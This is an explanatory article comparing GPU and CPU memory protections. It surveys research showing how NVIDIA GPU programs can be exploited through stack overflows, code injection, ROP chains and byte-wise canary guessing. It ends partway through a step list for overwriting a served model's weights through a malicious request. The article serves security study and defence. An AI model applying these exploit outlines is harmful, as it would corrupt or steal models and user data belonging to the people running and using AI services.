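# GPU memory protection compared with CPUs, and attacks on AI systems through accelerators

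## How does a GPU's memory work, and how do CPUs protect theirs?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that applies the same operation to many pieces of data at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, and programmers later used them for other work that requires huge numbers of similar calculations, such as weather prediction and neural networks. Most AI models now train and run on GPUs. While a model runs, the GPU's own memory holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the text its users send, and the program code that does the arithmetic. Someone who can read that memory can copy the model or the text, and someone who can write to it can change the model's answers.

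Memory protection is the set of hardware and software rules that determine which parts of memory a program may read, write or execute. The central processing unit (CPU), a computer's general-purpose processor, acquired many of its rules in response to attacks. GPUs have only some of the same rules. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert note in *SoK*, a survey of defences against memory attacks, that NVIDIA's GPUs still lack basic features that CPUs have had for over two decades. Most public research on GPU memory protection concerns NVIDIA's hardware, and researchers tend to use NVIDIA's terms even for ideas that also apply to other makers' chips.

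### The processor and its memory

A GPU works under the direction of a CPU. NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, an introduction to CUDA, calls the CPU and its memory the host, and the GPU and its memory the device. CUDA is NVIDIA's extension of C++ for writing GPU programs. Every CUDA program starts on the host, copies data to the device, launches a function there and collects the result. NVIDIA calls such a function a "kernel". The privileged core of Linux or Windows is also called a kernel, so it is safer to say "GPU kernel" or "operating-system kernel".

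A GPU consists of tens to hundreds of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each with its own arithmetic units and a small amount of very fast memory. Launching a GPU kernel starts many threads, often millions, that all run the same code. The threads are divided into blocks. Each block runs on one SM, which executes its threads in groups of 32 called warps. The threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same time. If only some of them take a branch, the rest sit idle while those threads run it. Each thread has a number, which it uses to select its piece of the data.

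The registers are closest to the arithmetic units and hold the values a thread is using. Each SM also has a first-level (L1) cache for recently used data, and all the SMs share a larger second-level (L2) cache. Behind the caches is device memory, which consists of gigabytes of DRAM and works on the same principle as a computer's main memory. *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) describes two common types, GDDR in desktop cards and HBM (high-bandwidth memory) in servers. The difference matters for attacks that flip bits in the memory cells.

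### Global, local and shared memory

CUDA programmers work with memory spaces rather than chips, and three of these spaces hold most of what a program uses. NVIDIA's *Writing SIMT Kernels* gives their scope and lifetime as follows.

| Space | Who may access it | How long the data last | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Every thread of every GPU kernel in the program | Until the program frees the memory or ends | Device memory |
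| Local | One thread | Until the GPU kernel finishes | Device memory |
| Shared | The threads of one block | Until the GPU kernel finishes | On the SM |

Local memory is called "local" because only one thread can use it, but it is stored in the same DRAM chips as global memory. It holds the thread's stack, which is the working area for the function the thread is running, and any values that don't fit in the thread's registers. Shared memory is a small scratchpad on the SM that lets the threads of a block exchange results without using the slower DRAM.

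The machine code only partly separates the three memory spaces. Guo and colleagues list load and store instructions specific to each space, and also a generic pair that works on all three. The address used with the generic pair determines which space the thread accesses.

### Addresses and page tables

Programs on a GPU, like those on a CPU, use virtual addresses, which have meaning only within one program. At each access, the GPU's memory management unit (MMU) uses a page table to translate the virtual address into a physical location. The GPU driver, the privileged host software that allocates GPU memory, sets up a separate page table for each program. A program cannot reach memory that does not appear in its table, and this is the main barrier between two programs on one card.

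A single flat table for the whole address range would be enormous, so the page table is a tree. Guo and colleagues report 49-bit virtual addresses and five levels on recent NVIDIA GPUs. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that on an RTX A6000 workstation card the number of levels depends on the size of the page, the unit in which the driver allocates memory. Pages of 2 megabytes need four levels, while pages of 64 or 4 kilobytes need five. For an address in a 2-megabyte page, the lowest 21 bits give the position within the page. The MMU splits the other 28 bits into parts, one for each level. Each part selects an entry in that level's table, which points to a table at the next level. The last entry holds the number of the physical page and a few flags, including a read-only bit, a privilege bit and a two-bit field for whether the page is in GPU memory or host memory.

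That last field exists because a GPU program can also use host memory. On the systems NVIDIA now supports, the CPU and all the GPUs each have their own part of a single virtual address range, so a program can tell from an address which memory it belongs to. With an ordinary allocation, only the processor on which the program allocated the memory can use it. With unified memory, the driver moves pages between the host and GPU as each needs them.

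The page tables are stored in GPU memory, though the driver keeps a copy on the host. User code normally has no address that maps to them. But they share memory chips with every program's data, and a program that could rewrite its own page table entries could map any physical page on the card.

### Who holds privilege

User code has the least privilege on a GPU. A CUDA program can request memory and launch GPU kernels only through the driver's interfaces, and those kernels can access only what the driver has mapped for them.

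The driver runs on the host with operating-system kernel privileges. It builds the page tables, switches between programs and sends commands to the card. Lin and colleagues count a party as privileged on the GPU if it can do what the driver can, such as read and write any GPU memory.

Some control over the GPU has moved from the CPU to the card itself. Many NVIDIA GPUs contain a small extra processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), which takes over start-up and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the CPU, according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*. NVIDIA has made this the default from its Turing generation of 2018 onwards. A note from the company's engineers, reproduced in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, describes the driver as split between the host CPU and the GSP.

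Software on the GSP must therefore be protected from tampering. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, which covers the Ampere generation of 2020 and earlier designs, describes a chain of signature checks. A boot program in read-only memory checks the most trusted firmware, which has access to almost everything on the chip. That firmware then checks the GSP's main program and starts it at a lower level of trust. The chain stops attackers from substituting their own firmware, but it does not protect against mistakes in firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

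### One request, there and back

Suppose a company runs a language model on one GPU. Before any customer connects, the serving program starts on the host, and the driver gives it a page table on the card and loads the machine code of the GPU kernels into device memory. The program then reads the weights from disk into host memory and copies them to global memory, where every request uses the same copy until the program frees it or shuts down.

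A customer's prompt arrives over the network and is first stored in host memory. The serving program turns the text into numbers, copies them into a buffer in global memory and launches a series of GPU kernels. In each kernel, thread blocks fetch portions of the weights and the input, multiply them using registers and shared memory, and write the results back to global memory for the next kernel to read. A GPU kernel cannot return a value to the host directly, so the host copies the results out of global memory and turns them back into text. A language model repeats the calculation for each new piece of the answer.

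Weights, prompts and code share one device memory and one page table. If one program serves a thousand customers, all their prompts are in the same address space, because page tables only separate programs from each other. The serving program therefore has to keep each customer's text away from the others.

### Memory errors

A program is memory-safe if it accesses only memory it owns, and only while it owns it. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a 2013 survey of attacks and defences on CPUs by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, calls a breach of the first condition a spatial error and a breach of the second a temporal error. In the typical temporal error, a program frees a block of memory but keeps a pointer to it, then uses that pointer after the block has been reused for other data.

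The best-known spatial error is the buffer overflow, a read or write past the end of an allocated block. The *Secure by Design Alert* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, distinguishes overflows on the stack from overflows on the heap, the region from which programs request memory as they run. C and C++ leave bounds checking to the programmer, and CUDA inherits this from C++. Guo and colleagues cite reports from Google and Microsoft that memory errors caused about 70 per cent of the security issues the two companies fixed in their products.

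An introductory example in NVIDIA's guide, a GPU kernel that adds two lists of numbers with one thread per element, includes the necessary bounds check. Threads launch in whole blocks, so with blocks of 256, a list of 1,000 numbers takes four blocks, or 1,024 threads, which is 24 more than needed. One line of the kernel compares each thread's index with the length of the list and lets the thread proceed only if the index is smaller. If the programmer forgets that line, or takes the length from a user without checking it, the extra threads write past the end of the list.

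On a CPU, attackers learned early to use buffer overflows to take control of a program. The stack holds a function's variables and, near them, the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the function ends. An overflow that reaches the return address lets the attacker choose what code runs next. In the classic attack, the new address pointed to a buffer that the attacker had just filled with machine code.

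### The defences of CPUs

The oldest barrier is a separate address space for each program. The operating system gives every process its own page table, and the CPU checks each load, store and instruction fetch against it. This stops one program from reading or altering another's memory, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has taken control of the program that holds the data.

Privilege rings protect the page tables themselves. A CPU runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode and the operating-system kernel in a privileged one; on Intel and AMD chips these are rings 3 and 0. Only privileged code can change page tables or command devices, so an ordinary program must request these operations from the kernel and cannot give itself access to the whole machine. However, drivers usually run in privileged mode too, so a bug in a driver can be as useful to an attacker as a bug in the kernel.

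W^X (write XOR execute) is the rule that a page of memory may be writable or executable but never both. It blocks code injection, the classic attack, because the buffer that the attacker fills is writable and therefore can't be executed. It also stops an attacker from overwriting the program's existing code. The check adds almost no overhead, since the CPU reads the permission from the page table anyway. Szekeres and colleagues note one exception for web browsers, which compile code as they run and briefly keep it on a writable page.

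Attackers got around W^X by reusing existing code. In return-oriented programming (ROP), the attacker writes a series of return addresses onto the stack, each pointing to a fragment of the program or its libraries, and the fragments run in sequence to do what the attacker wants. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) blocks this by loading code and data at unpredictable addresses, so that the attacker does not know where the fragments are. It fails if a second bug leaks an address or if some code always loads at the same address. In 2013 most Linux distributions still loaded the main program at a fixed address to avoid an average slowdown of about 10 per cent.

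A stack canary is a random value that the compiler places between a function's buffers and its return address. The function checks the value before it returns and halts the program if the value has changed. This detects an overflow that writes continuously from a buffer into the return address, but not a write that skips the canary, as happens when the attacker controls an array index. For this reason, Szekeres and colleagues rank canaries among the weakest of the common protections.

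W^X, ASLR and canaries mainly protect the path a program takes through its code, but an attacker does not always need to change that path. Szekeres and colleagues describe a data-only attack, in which an attacker overwrites, for example, a variable that records whether a user is an administrator. The program then grants administrator access while running its original code. Model weights are data too, so an attacker who can alter them can change a model's behaviour without injecting or redirecting any code.

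The IOMMU (input/output memory management unit) protects host memory from improper access by devices such as GPUs, disks and network cards, which can read and write it directly, without the CPU's involvement. Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2017) explain in *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* that these accesses bypass the CPU's own MMU. The GPU driver checks the access rights once, in software, when it maps a region of host memory for the GPU. *VFIO*, in the Linux kernel documentation, calls such direct access the greatest risk to a system's integrity.

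*IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability*, by Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues, describes how an operating system uses an IOMMU to approve a region of memory before a transfer and withdraw the approval afterwards. The hardware refuses any request outside that region, which stops a faulty or hostile device from accessing the rest of host memory. Using the IOMMU is optional, and it slows down programs that move a lot of data. It also can't check whether what a device writes inside an approved region is safe, so a hostile GPU may still be able to attack a driver that trusts the region's contents.

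### Four attackers

How much this matters depends on the attacker's access. A remote user has the least, since they can send requests to a model and read the replies but cannot run code on the machine. Singh, Na and colleagues (2026) assume this attacker in *CuFuzz*, their work on finding bugs in CUDA programs. They also assume that the operating system, driver and hardware are sound, and the danger is an input that reaches a GPU kernel containing a memory error. The remote user can reach the GPU's memory only through such a bug or one in the host part of the serving program.

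A co-tenant runs programs on the same physical GPU as the victim, often legitimately, as another customer or another team in the same company. Lin and colleagues describe two ways of sharing. Programs can take turns on the card, or GPU kernels from different users can run at the same time through an NVIDIA service called MPS (Multi-Process Service). Either way, the co-tenant can already run CUDA code on the card and doesn't need a bug in the victim's program. The driver and the page tables it maintains separate the co-tenant from the victim's weights and prompts.

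The third attacker is a user who can run their own code on a machine, such as a student with an account on a laboratory workstation or an intruder who has obtained an ordinary employee's login. They target the host, including its files, its other users and the administrator's powers, and can do so even if no one else is using the GPU. They attack through the driver or through the GPU's access to host memory, so the privilege rings and the IOMMU must stop them.

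The machine's operator already has those powers. For a customer who rents GPUs to run a private model, the operator is the cloud company, its staff, or anyone who has broken into its systems. Address spaces, rings and the IOMMU don't stop an operator, who controls the software that configures them. Zhu and colleagues tested PixelVault, a 2014 design for keeping encryption keys safe on a GPU, and broke it on NVIDIA cards of the time. PixelVault was meant to withstand an adversary nearly as strong as the operator, one who could run code at any privilege level and reach all the hardware once the system had started cleanly. A customer who does not trust the operator needs protection that the operator cannot switch off. Confidential computing aims to provide this through hardware isolation and encryption that shut out even the machine's owner.

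## Why do GPUs lack protections that CPUs have?

CPU makers and operating-system developers added defences such as W^X and ASLR gradually, in response to attacks. The PaX project introduced ASLR in a Linux patch in July 2001, according to *A survey of Hardware-based Control Flow Integrity (CFI)* (2017). Most Linux distributions now enable it by default, as Ubuntu's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)* notes. *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017) lists two further measures, in which the CPU stops privileged code from executing or reading memory that belongs to ordinary programs.

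*CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) describes GPUs as hardware with little history of exposure to malicious users or of hardening against them. At first, programs could use GPUs only through graphics interfaces such as OpenGL and DirectX, according to Guo and colleagues. A typical card had one user, whose own software controlled what it drew.

With CUDA, the same cards began to run C++ code with pointers, function calls, recursion and objects. Each of these features allows a kind of memory error already familiar on CPUs, but CUDA did not include the CPU defences. It was also unclear what an attacker would gain. On a CPU, injected code usually calls the operating system to obtain more powers. Miele (2015), in *Buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CUDA*, pointed out that a GPU has no operating system to call, so an attacker could at most corrupt a calculation or divert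 threads to the wrong part of the program. Miele saw no concrete threat yet but expected the problem to grow if GPU software spread.

### The cost of checking every thread

The gap also has engineering causes. A GPU is fast because it runs thousands of threads at once, and any check in the code runs in all of them. In NVIDIA's example of a GPU kernel that adds two lists of numbers, each thread reads two values and writes one. For lists of a million numbers, a compiler that put a bounds check before every access would add three million comparisons to a calculation that needs only a million additions.

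Checks also use registers. The threads on an SM divide one set of registers among themselves, so the more registers each thread needs, the fewer threads fit. Current NVIDIA SMs have 65,536 registers of 32 bits each. If a GPU kernel uses 64 registers per thread, an SM can hold 1,024 of its threads. If a bounds check then keeps the start and end addresses of two buffers in registers, those four 64-bit addresses take eight more registers per thread. The kernel now needs 72 registers per thread, and only 896 threads fit. GPUs hide the slowness of DRAM by switching to another warp whenever one is waiting for data, so with fewer threads the arithmetic units are more often idle.

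Researchers have proposed several defences for GPU programs, but Roels and colleagues found that none had been adopted in practice. Some make programs too slow. Others cover only part of the GPU's memory, miss writes that jump over the edge of a buffer, or need new hardware.

Performance overhead is a good explanation for the lack of bounds checks, but a poor one for some of the other gaps. Checking a permission in the page table should add as little overhead on a GPU as on a CPU, and loading library code at a random address doesn't slow the program once it is running. Guo and colleagues found one NVIDIA library at a fixed address and could not tell why the company had chosen this. The likelier reason these protections are missing is that nobody had attacked GPU programs in a way that pressured NVIDIA to add them.

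### Machine code without a manual

Few people attacked GPU programs partly because few people could read them. NVIDIA's compiler first turns CUDA code into PTX, an intermediate language that NVIDIA documents and keeps stable. It then turns PTX into SASS, the machine code that the card executes, which NVIDIA changes from one generation to the next. When Miele began, NVIDIA had recently released a disassembler and a list of SASS instructions without explaining what the instructions did or how to write them, so Miele had to work by trial and error.

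Ten years later, Roels and colleagues still found little documentation. They wanted to read machine code in a dump of GPU memory, but NVIDIA's tools accept only well-formed program files, so they wrote their own disassembler. They first had to work out the instruction format of the 2018 Turing generation. Each instruction has 16 bytes. Twelve hold the operation, its operands and a field that determines whether a thread carries it out, three control scheduling, and one is unused.

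Guo and colleagues had a similar problem with the page tables, which user code cannot see. They copied the card's memory to the host and searched it for the tables, using the format in NVIDIA's published documents and driver source code. Without these sources, their findings on page permissions would have been much harder to obtain. NVIDIA's secrecy made weaknesses slower to find but did not remove them.

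The closed machine code also makes it harder to adapt CPU defences to the GPU. Control-flow integrity (CFI) defences check, before each return or indirect jump, whether the program should allow the destination. Recent Intel and Arm CPUs support CFI in hardware. *WARPGUARD* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) explains why it does not transfer directly to CUDA. Many GPU kernels reach the user as machine code without source. The compiler may have merged a function into its caller, so that no return is left to check, or may have kept the return address in a register. One instruction also serves a whole warp, whose threads may each have a different destination. A defence must therefore work on the final SASS and determine which destinations are legitimate for each instruction. Santos-Grueiro's prototype does this for some instructions but leaves others unprotected because the binary doesn't contain enough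 evidence.

### The early studies and their reversal

Miele tested a Kepler-generation GTX Titan Black with CUDA 6.5. The test program copied a user's input into a 16-element buffer without checking its length, then used the input to select one of eight functions from a list of pointers stored nearby. The program behaved normally with inputs of up to 26 numbers, but with 27 the overflow replaced the pointer it was about to use, and the thread ran a function reserved for administrators. In a second program, the buffer was on the heap beside a C++ object, and an overflow made the object use a forged list of functions. This attack required knowing heap addresses, which were predictable.

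Two classic CPU attacks failed, however. Miele could not overwrite a return address, because the card seemed to store it at an unknown location away from the stack. Miele also could not jump to machine code in the input buffer, and concluded that code and data had separate address spaces and that simple code injection was impossible.

Guo and colleagues describe two later studies that mostly agreed. Di, Sun and Chen (2016) examined heap overflows in more detail on a GeForce GTX 750 Ti (Maxwell generation). Park, Kwon and colleagues (2021) used a GTX 950 (Maxwell) and a GTX 1050 (Pascal). They too concluded that the return address was hidden, but they also found that a GPU program can overwrite its own code. The common view at that point was that an attacker could corrupt data and function pointers on a GPU, but not change return addresses or inject code.

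All these cards predate Volta, NVIDIA's 2017 generation, which introduced a new instruction set. Guo and colleagues repeated the investigation on newer cards. They wrote a GPU kernel that only called one function, which filled a 64-byte array with a recognisable value. Just before the function returned, they dumped the card's memory and found the return address on the thread's stack, close to the array. They then overwrote the return address by writing past the end of the array, and the thread continued from the address they had chosen.

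Code injection also worked. When the researchers pointed the return address at data in global memory or on the stack, the GPU executed the data as code. This failed only with shared memory. They confirmed their findings on five GPUs from four generations: the V100 (Volta), the RTX 2070 (Turing), the RTX 3080 and A100 (Ampere) and the RTX 4090 (Ada Lovelace). The results did not depend on the driver, and the drivers they used dated from July 2021 to March 2024.

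The tests by Guo and colleagues show that the early studies' conclusions cannot be relied on for GPUs from Volta to Ada Lovelace. The early studies may still have been right about their own hardware, since Guo and colleagues did not rerun the tests on older cards. Miele's card expressed function addresses as offsets from the start of the program's code, whereas the return instruction on the newer cards takes a full virtual address. That difference may explain why Miele could not reach injected code.

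An overflow on a GPU doesn't always give an attacker control, because the compiler usually keeps the return address in a register, where an overflow can't reach it. It moves the address to the stack only when it has trouble keeping that register free, for example because the function calls itself or has too many local variables. This almost never happens in NVIDIA's heavily optimised mathematics libraries, so design for speed gives GPU programs some accidental protection.

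Santos-Grueiro tried to measure how far this protection extends. In one audit of 125 CUDA artifacts, 86 contained no return or indirect jump that an attacker could redirect. To exploit a return, an attacker needs a function that stores its return address in writable memory, a bug that lets the attacker's input reach that memory, and code that loads the altered address and uses it. Santos-Grueiro found functions that looked suitable in other developers' programs, but no naturally occurring case shown to meet all three conditions. The search was limited, and Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that none exist.

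### Protection by protection

The table compares common CPU protections with those on NVIDIA's GPUs. The last column lists the GPU generations on which researchers tested each point.

| Protection | CPUs | NVIDIA GPUs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate address spaces | One page table per process | One page table per program | Ampere |
| Data pages cannot execute | Standard | Absent; the page table has no execute bit | Volta to Ada Lovelace |
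| Code pages cannot change | Standard | Possible, but the driver leaves the read-only bit unset | Volta to Ada Lovelace |
| ASLR | On by default in most systems | Present but weak; no effect under NVIDIA's vGPU | Turing, Ampere |
| Stack canaries | In common use | A compiler option with gaps | Turing |
| Checks on jumps and returns | Hardware support in recent chips | Only a research prototype | Mainly Ada Lovelace |
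| Bounds checks in C++ | Left to the programmer | Left to the programmer | Ampere, Hopper |
| Response to a failed canary check | The process ends | The GPU kernel ends; the host program continues | Turing |

Separate address spaces are the strongest protection GPUs have, because they confine an ordinary overflow to the program where it occurs. The other rows concern what happens inside a single program.

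#### Writable and executable pages

NVIDIA's page-table format lacks the execute permission that W^X needs, so the GPU runs instructions at an address without checking whether that address belongs to a program's code. The format does have a read-only bit, but in the page tables that Guo and colleagues recovered, the bit was unset on every page, including pages of code.

To test whether the bit has any effect, they set it by hand while a CUDA program was running, and the GPU then blocked all changes to that page. The driver could therefore protect code pages on existing cards. That would provide only half of W^X, because an attacker could still execute data. To prevent this, NVIDIA would have to add an execute permission to the page-table format and make the hardware check it. Roels and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current hardware still did not support W^X.

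#### Address randomisation

CUDA's version of ASLR follows the host operating system's setting, so the GPU driver randomises addresses if the host does. Guo and colleagues found two exceptions, one of which is vGPU, NVIDIA's software for sharing a card among virtual machines. ASLR has no effect there, even if the user has turned it on. In their test on an A100 under vGPU, code addresses were predictable and stayed the same from run to run.

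The other exception was the part of the CUDA driver library that runs on the GPU, which the driver loads with every CUDA program. Guo and colleagues found this code at a fixed address even under full randomisation. An attacker could study the library on one card and then know where to find the same code on other cards of that generation with the same version of CUDA.

Roels and colleagues contradict this last finding. On a Quadro T400, a small workstation card of the Turing generation, they saw the library's code move along with the rest. Guo and colleagues had also tested a Turing card, so the generation alone does not explain the disagreement. The newest driver in the earlier work was version 550.67, whereas Roels and colleagues used 560.35. NVIDIA may have changed how the library loads between the two versions, though neither team establishes this. It is safer for an operator with an older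 driver to assume that the library is at a fixed address.

The randomisation is weak even with the library included. Roels and colleagues measured at most 20 random bits in an address, or about a million possibilities. The driver chooses these bits once, when the host process starts, and they stay the same for every GPU kernel that the process launches. A model server may run for weeks, which gives an attacker a long time to guess an address or find a leak.

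A leaked address also reveals more on a GPU than on a CPU. According to *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks*, ordinary CPU systems randomise the starting points of a program's code, libraries, heap and stack. CUDA instead moves all pages of code by the same distance, so anyone who learns the address of one function can calculate the address of every other, including those in the libraries. GPU programs also tend to express jumps as distances from the current position, and those distances don't change, so an attacker may not need the full address. Roels and colleagues call the resulting randomisation "a mere nuisance for attackers".

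Santos-Grueiro cites *Demystifying and Exploiting ASLR on NVIDIA GPUs* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) among the studies that weaken the assumption that GPU code runs in isolation.

#### Stack canaries

Guo and colleagues reported in 2024 that NVIDIA had not adopted stack canaries. Roels and colleagues, using a later version of CUDA (12.6), found that NVIDIA's compiler offers them as an option. When a developer turns the option on, the compiler adds an eight-byte canary between a function's local variables and its saved registers, which include the return address if it is on the stack. One byte of the canary is always zero, and the other seven are random.

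The compiler adds a canary only to functions it classifies as high-risk. Roels and colleagues found that a function gets none if its largest buffer is 40 bytes or less. Even with the canary option turned on, they overflowed such a buffer, changed the return address and took control of the thread.

The response to a failed check is also weaker than on a CPU. When a GPU kernel finds that its canary has changed, it stops, but the host program keeps running and launches the next kernel with the same canary. This lets an attacker guess the canary one byte at a time. They send an input that overwrites only the first random byte. If the kernel stops, the guess was wrong and they try another value, and if it finishes normally, they move on to the next byte. Each byte has 256 possible values, so seven bytes take at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 attempts. If the canary changed after every failure, the attacker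 would have to guess all seven bytes at once, out of 2<sup>56</sup> possibilities, or about 72 quadrillion.

This attack requires a bug that lets the attacker control exactly how many bytes overflow, and a host program that keeps running after errors. A program that checked for failed kernels could restart after the first few, and the new process would have a new canary. Roels and colleagues recommend a new canary for each kernel launch and expect the slowdown to be negligible, since a launch is already slow.

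#### Bounds and faults

CUDA inherits its lack of bounds checks from C++, so GPUs and CPUs differ less in this row than in the others. On both, the MMU checks only whether a page is mapped, and an access to an unmapped page causes an error. If a program writes past the end of one buffer and into another of its own buffers, the address is valid, so the MMU allows the write.

Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, measured how often such errors take effect. They wrote 149 small CUDA programs, each with one memory or timing error, and ran them without added protection. In 104 of the 108 programs that accessed memory out of bounds, the error changed or revealed a value elsewhere in memory. The four exceptions ran past the entire region that the GPU reserves for local or shared memory.

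The tests also showed that ordinary GPU memory stays readable after a program frees it, so an old pointer can still return the previous contents. But when a program frees managed memory, which the driver moves between host and GPU, the driver removes the mapping, so a later access causes a fault.

NVIDIA provides a checking tool, Compute Sanitizer, for use during development. Its memory checker detected 18 of the 144 errors that Singh and colleagues tested it on. In ordinary global memory, it caught overflows that crossed a freed gap but missed those that landed in another buffer still in use. A program can therefore pass the check and still let one customer's input overwrite another customer's data.

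### Newer GPUs and other makers

The evidence on Hopper, the data-centre generation that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, is partial. Singh and colleagues tested a GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU with an Arm-based CPU, and two Ampere cards, the RTX A5000 and the A100. All three gave identical results for every category of error, so the row on bounds checks also applies to Hopper. The tests did not examine execute permissions, ASLR or canaries.

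Newer software has not closed the gaps either. Santos-Grueiro worked mainly with an RTX 4070, an Ada Lovelace card, and version 13 of CUDA. In the test attacks, altering return addresses and function pointers still redirected a program to where the attacker wanted unless the prototype defence was on. Smaller checks on Turing, Ampere and Hopper cards were meant to test whether the prototype could handle their machine code, so they provide little evidence about the cards' own defences.

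None of these studies tested Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, or any AMD GPU, so the table's findings may not apply to them. AMD's chips have their own instruction sets and page-table formats, and may include different protections from NVIDIA's.

There is some evidence that the problem extends beyond NVIDIA. *PhantomMap* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies Arm's Mali, the most widely deployed GPU in mobile devices. It describes Mali as poorly protected compared with CPUs, which have mature defences, and notes that attackers now target GPUs to get around those defences. The paper is about phone security rather than AI services.

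### Why the gaps matter more now

When Miele tested the Titan Black, the worst likely result of an overflow was a wrong answer for the person who caused it. A GPU that serves an AI model holds weights that may have been expensive to train, and it uses the same copy of them to process requests from many people. A request that alters the weights therefore changes the answers that every later user gets.

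Cloud companies also use vGPU and similar software to divide one GPU among several customers' virtual machines. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) notes that these virtual GPUs are widely used and often handle sensitive information, but that researchers have rarely studied whether they leak it. Guo and colleagues found that ASLR has no effect on these same systems.

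Miele warned in 2015 that overflows on GPUs could become critical if GPUs and CPUs were tightly integrated, and the two have since become more integrated. *GHost in the SHELL* (Roh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Linux kernels and NVIDIA drivers let GPU kernels access host memory directly. This saves programmers from copying data back and forth, but it also lets a memory error on the GPU, where most of the CPU's defences are weak or missing, corrupt a host process's memory.

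## Can a bug in a GPU program let an attacker alter a model?

In laboratory tests, a bug in a GPU program has let researchers alter a model. Guo and colleagues used such a bug to send a model server an oversized input that overwrote the model's weights, which left some image classifiers guessing at random. They had planted the bug themselves, so their test shows what an attacker could do with one but doesn't measure how many AI systems contain one.

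### How an overflow gets from one memory space to another

CUDA's local memory is supposed to be private to one thread. To see how the GPU enforces this, Guo and colleagues ran a GPU kernel with 32 threads on an RTX 3080. Each thread filled its own small array with a value that identified the thread, then printed the array's address. All 32 threads printed the same virtual address, yet each read its own value from it.

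The program's page table had no entry for that address. Guo and colleagues infer that the GPU has a separate translation route for local memory. It identifies the address, or the instruction that uses it, as local, and combines the address with the thread's number to find the location in DRAM. NVIDIA has not published how this works, so the details are conjecture.

The arrays were still in ordinary device memory, and the page table mapped that memory at a second, unrelated virtual address. Access through the second address works the normal way and does not depend on the thread's number, so any thread that used the second address of thread 0's array read thread 0's data and could change it. Each piece of local memory therefore has two virtual addresses, one private and one open to every thread in the GPU kernel. A correct program never uses the open address, but an overflow can reach it.

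The layout of local memory also helps an attacker. The GPU stores the first four bytes of each thread's local memory side by side for all 32 threads in a warp, then the next four bytes, and so on, so a short, continuous run of writes through the open address can change the same variable in every thread of the warp.

How far an overflow reaches depends on the instruction that accesses the memory. Guo and colleagues tested both the instructions specific to each memory space and the generic ones that work on all three spaces.

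| Overflowing buffer | Instruction | Memory the overflow can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Global only | The program's global memory, and the local memory of any thread in the GPU kernel |
| Local | Local only | The same thread's local memory |
| Shared | Shared only | The same block's shared memory |
| Any of the three | Generic | Global memory, any thread's local memory, and the same block's shared memory |

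NVIDIA's compiler normally uses the specific instructions. When a developer turns on debugging, it switches to generic ones for global memory but still prefers the specific ones for local memory. In finished software, the most important crossing is therefore from global memory into the threads' stacks. This helps an attacker, because a user's input arrives in a global buffer.

### Taking control of a thread

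A function that has saved its return address on the stack reloads it just before ending and jumps there. An attacker who has overwritten the saved address can make the thread jump to machine code in the attacker's input. That code runs because NVIDIA's GPUs lack W^X.

ROP instead chains fragments of existing code, called "gadgets", that each end in a return instruction. On a GPU, a usable gadget must also load the next return address from the stack, because the return instruction reads its destination from a register. Guo and colleagues searched the NVIDIA library code that accompanies every CUDA program and found 190 return instructions. Only 52 belonged to usable gadgets, including seven that could write to memory, and these were too few for general calculations.

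Roels and colleagues found many more gadgets in the library code on a Quadro T400 with CUDA 12.6, which contained 380 return instructions and 278 usable gadgets, 64 of them distinct. They also found a use for fragments that Guo and colleagues had rejected for not loading a return address. A full gadget can run first and load two addresses, one that leads to the incomplete fragment and one for the fragment's own return.

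The larger set included fragments that overwrite the stack pointer, the register that marks the thread's place on the stack. An attacker can use these to create branches and loops, by skipping or repeating parts of the chain depending on a value. The library had only one fragment that adds two numbers and one that adds 1 to a number, but the researchers could build subtraction and multiplication from these and the conditional jumps. The resulting set is Turing-complete, which means it can express any calculation a computer can perform, within the memory available.

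NVIDIA could not fix this just by rewriting its library, because TensorFlow, Google's AI framework, contained 606 full gadgets and 9,295 incomplete ones in its own GPU code. PyTorch, another AI framework, had 8,317 incomplete gadgets but no full one to start a chain. Adding W^X would not be enough either. Roels and colleagues assumed that the GPU already had it, and their attack still worked because it runs only existing code.

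The attack has practical limits. The gadgets differ between CUDA and driver versions, so the attacker must know which versions the victim uses. The chain has to fit on the stack, where each full gadget takes 86 bytes on average. About a third of the gadgets contain an instruction that makes a thread wait for the rest of its warp, so the program freezes if the threads take different paths. The attacker avoids this by giving every thread the same chain.

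### Overwriting a model's weights

Park, Kwon and colleagues published the first attack of this kind on AI software, *Mind Control Attack*, in 2021. They exploited GPU memory errors to undermine deep-learning frameworks on two older cards. Guo and colleagues applied the same idea to a data-centre card in 2024, with a setup closer to a commercial service.

They ran their models in a virtual machine on an A100 that used vGPU. The attacker was a remote user who could only send requests but knew how the model's weights were arranged in memory. Because ASLR has no effect under vGPU, the attacker could also learn the code addresses in advance.

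The planted bug was in a function that multiplies a matrix by a vector. Each thread copied its portion of the vector from global memory into a 64-element local array without checking that the portion would fit. A service might use such a function to shrink images that are too large for the model, and the user's image would then determine the length of the vector.

The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker prepares an input large enough to overflow the array.
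2. They arrange its contents so that the copy fills each thread's array with machine code and replaces the return address with the address of that array.
3. They submit it as an ordinary request. When the function ends, each thread runs the attacker's code, which writes a chosen number over a range of weights.

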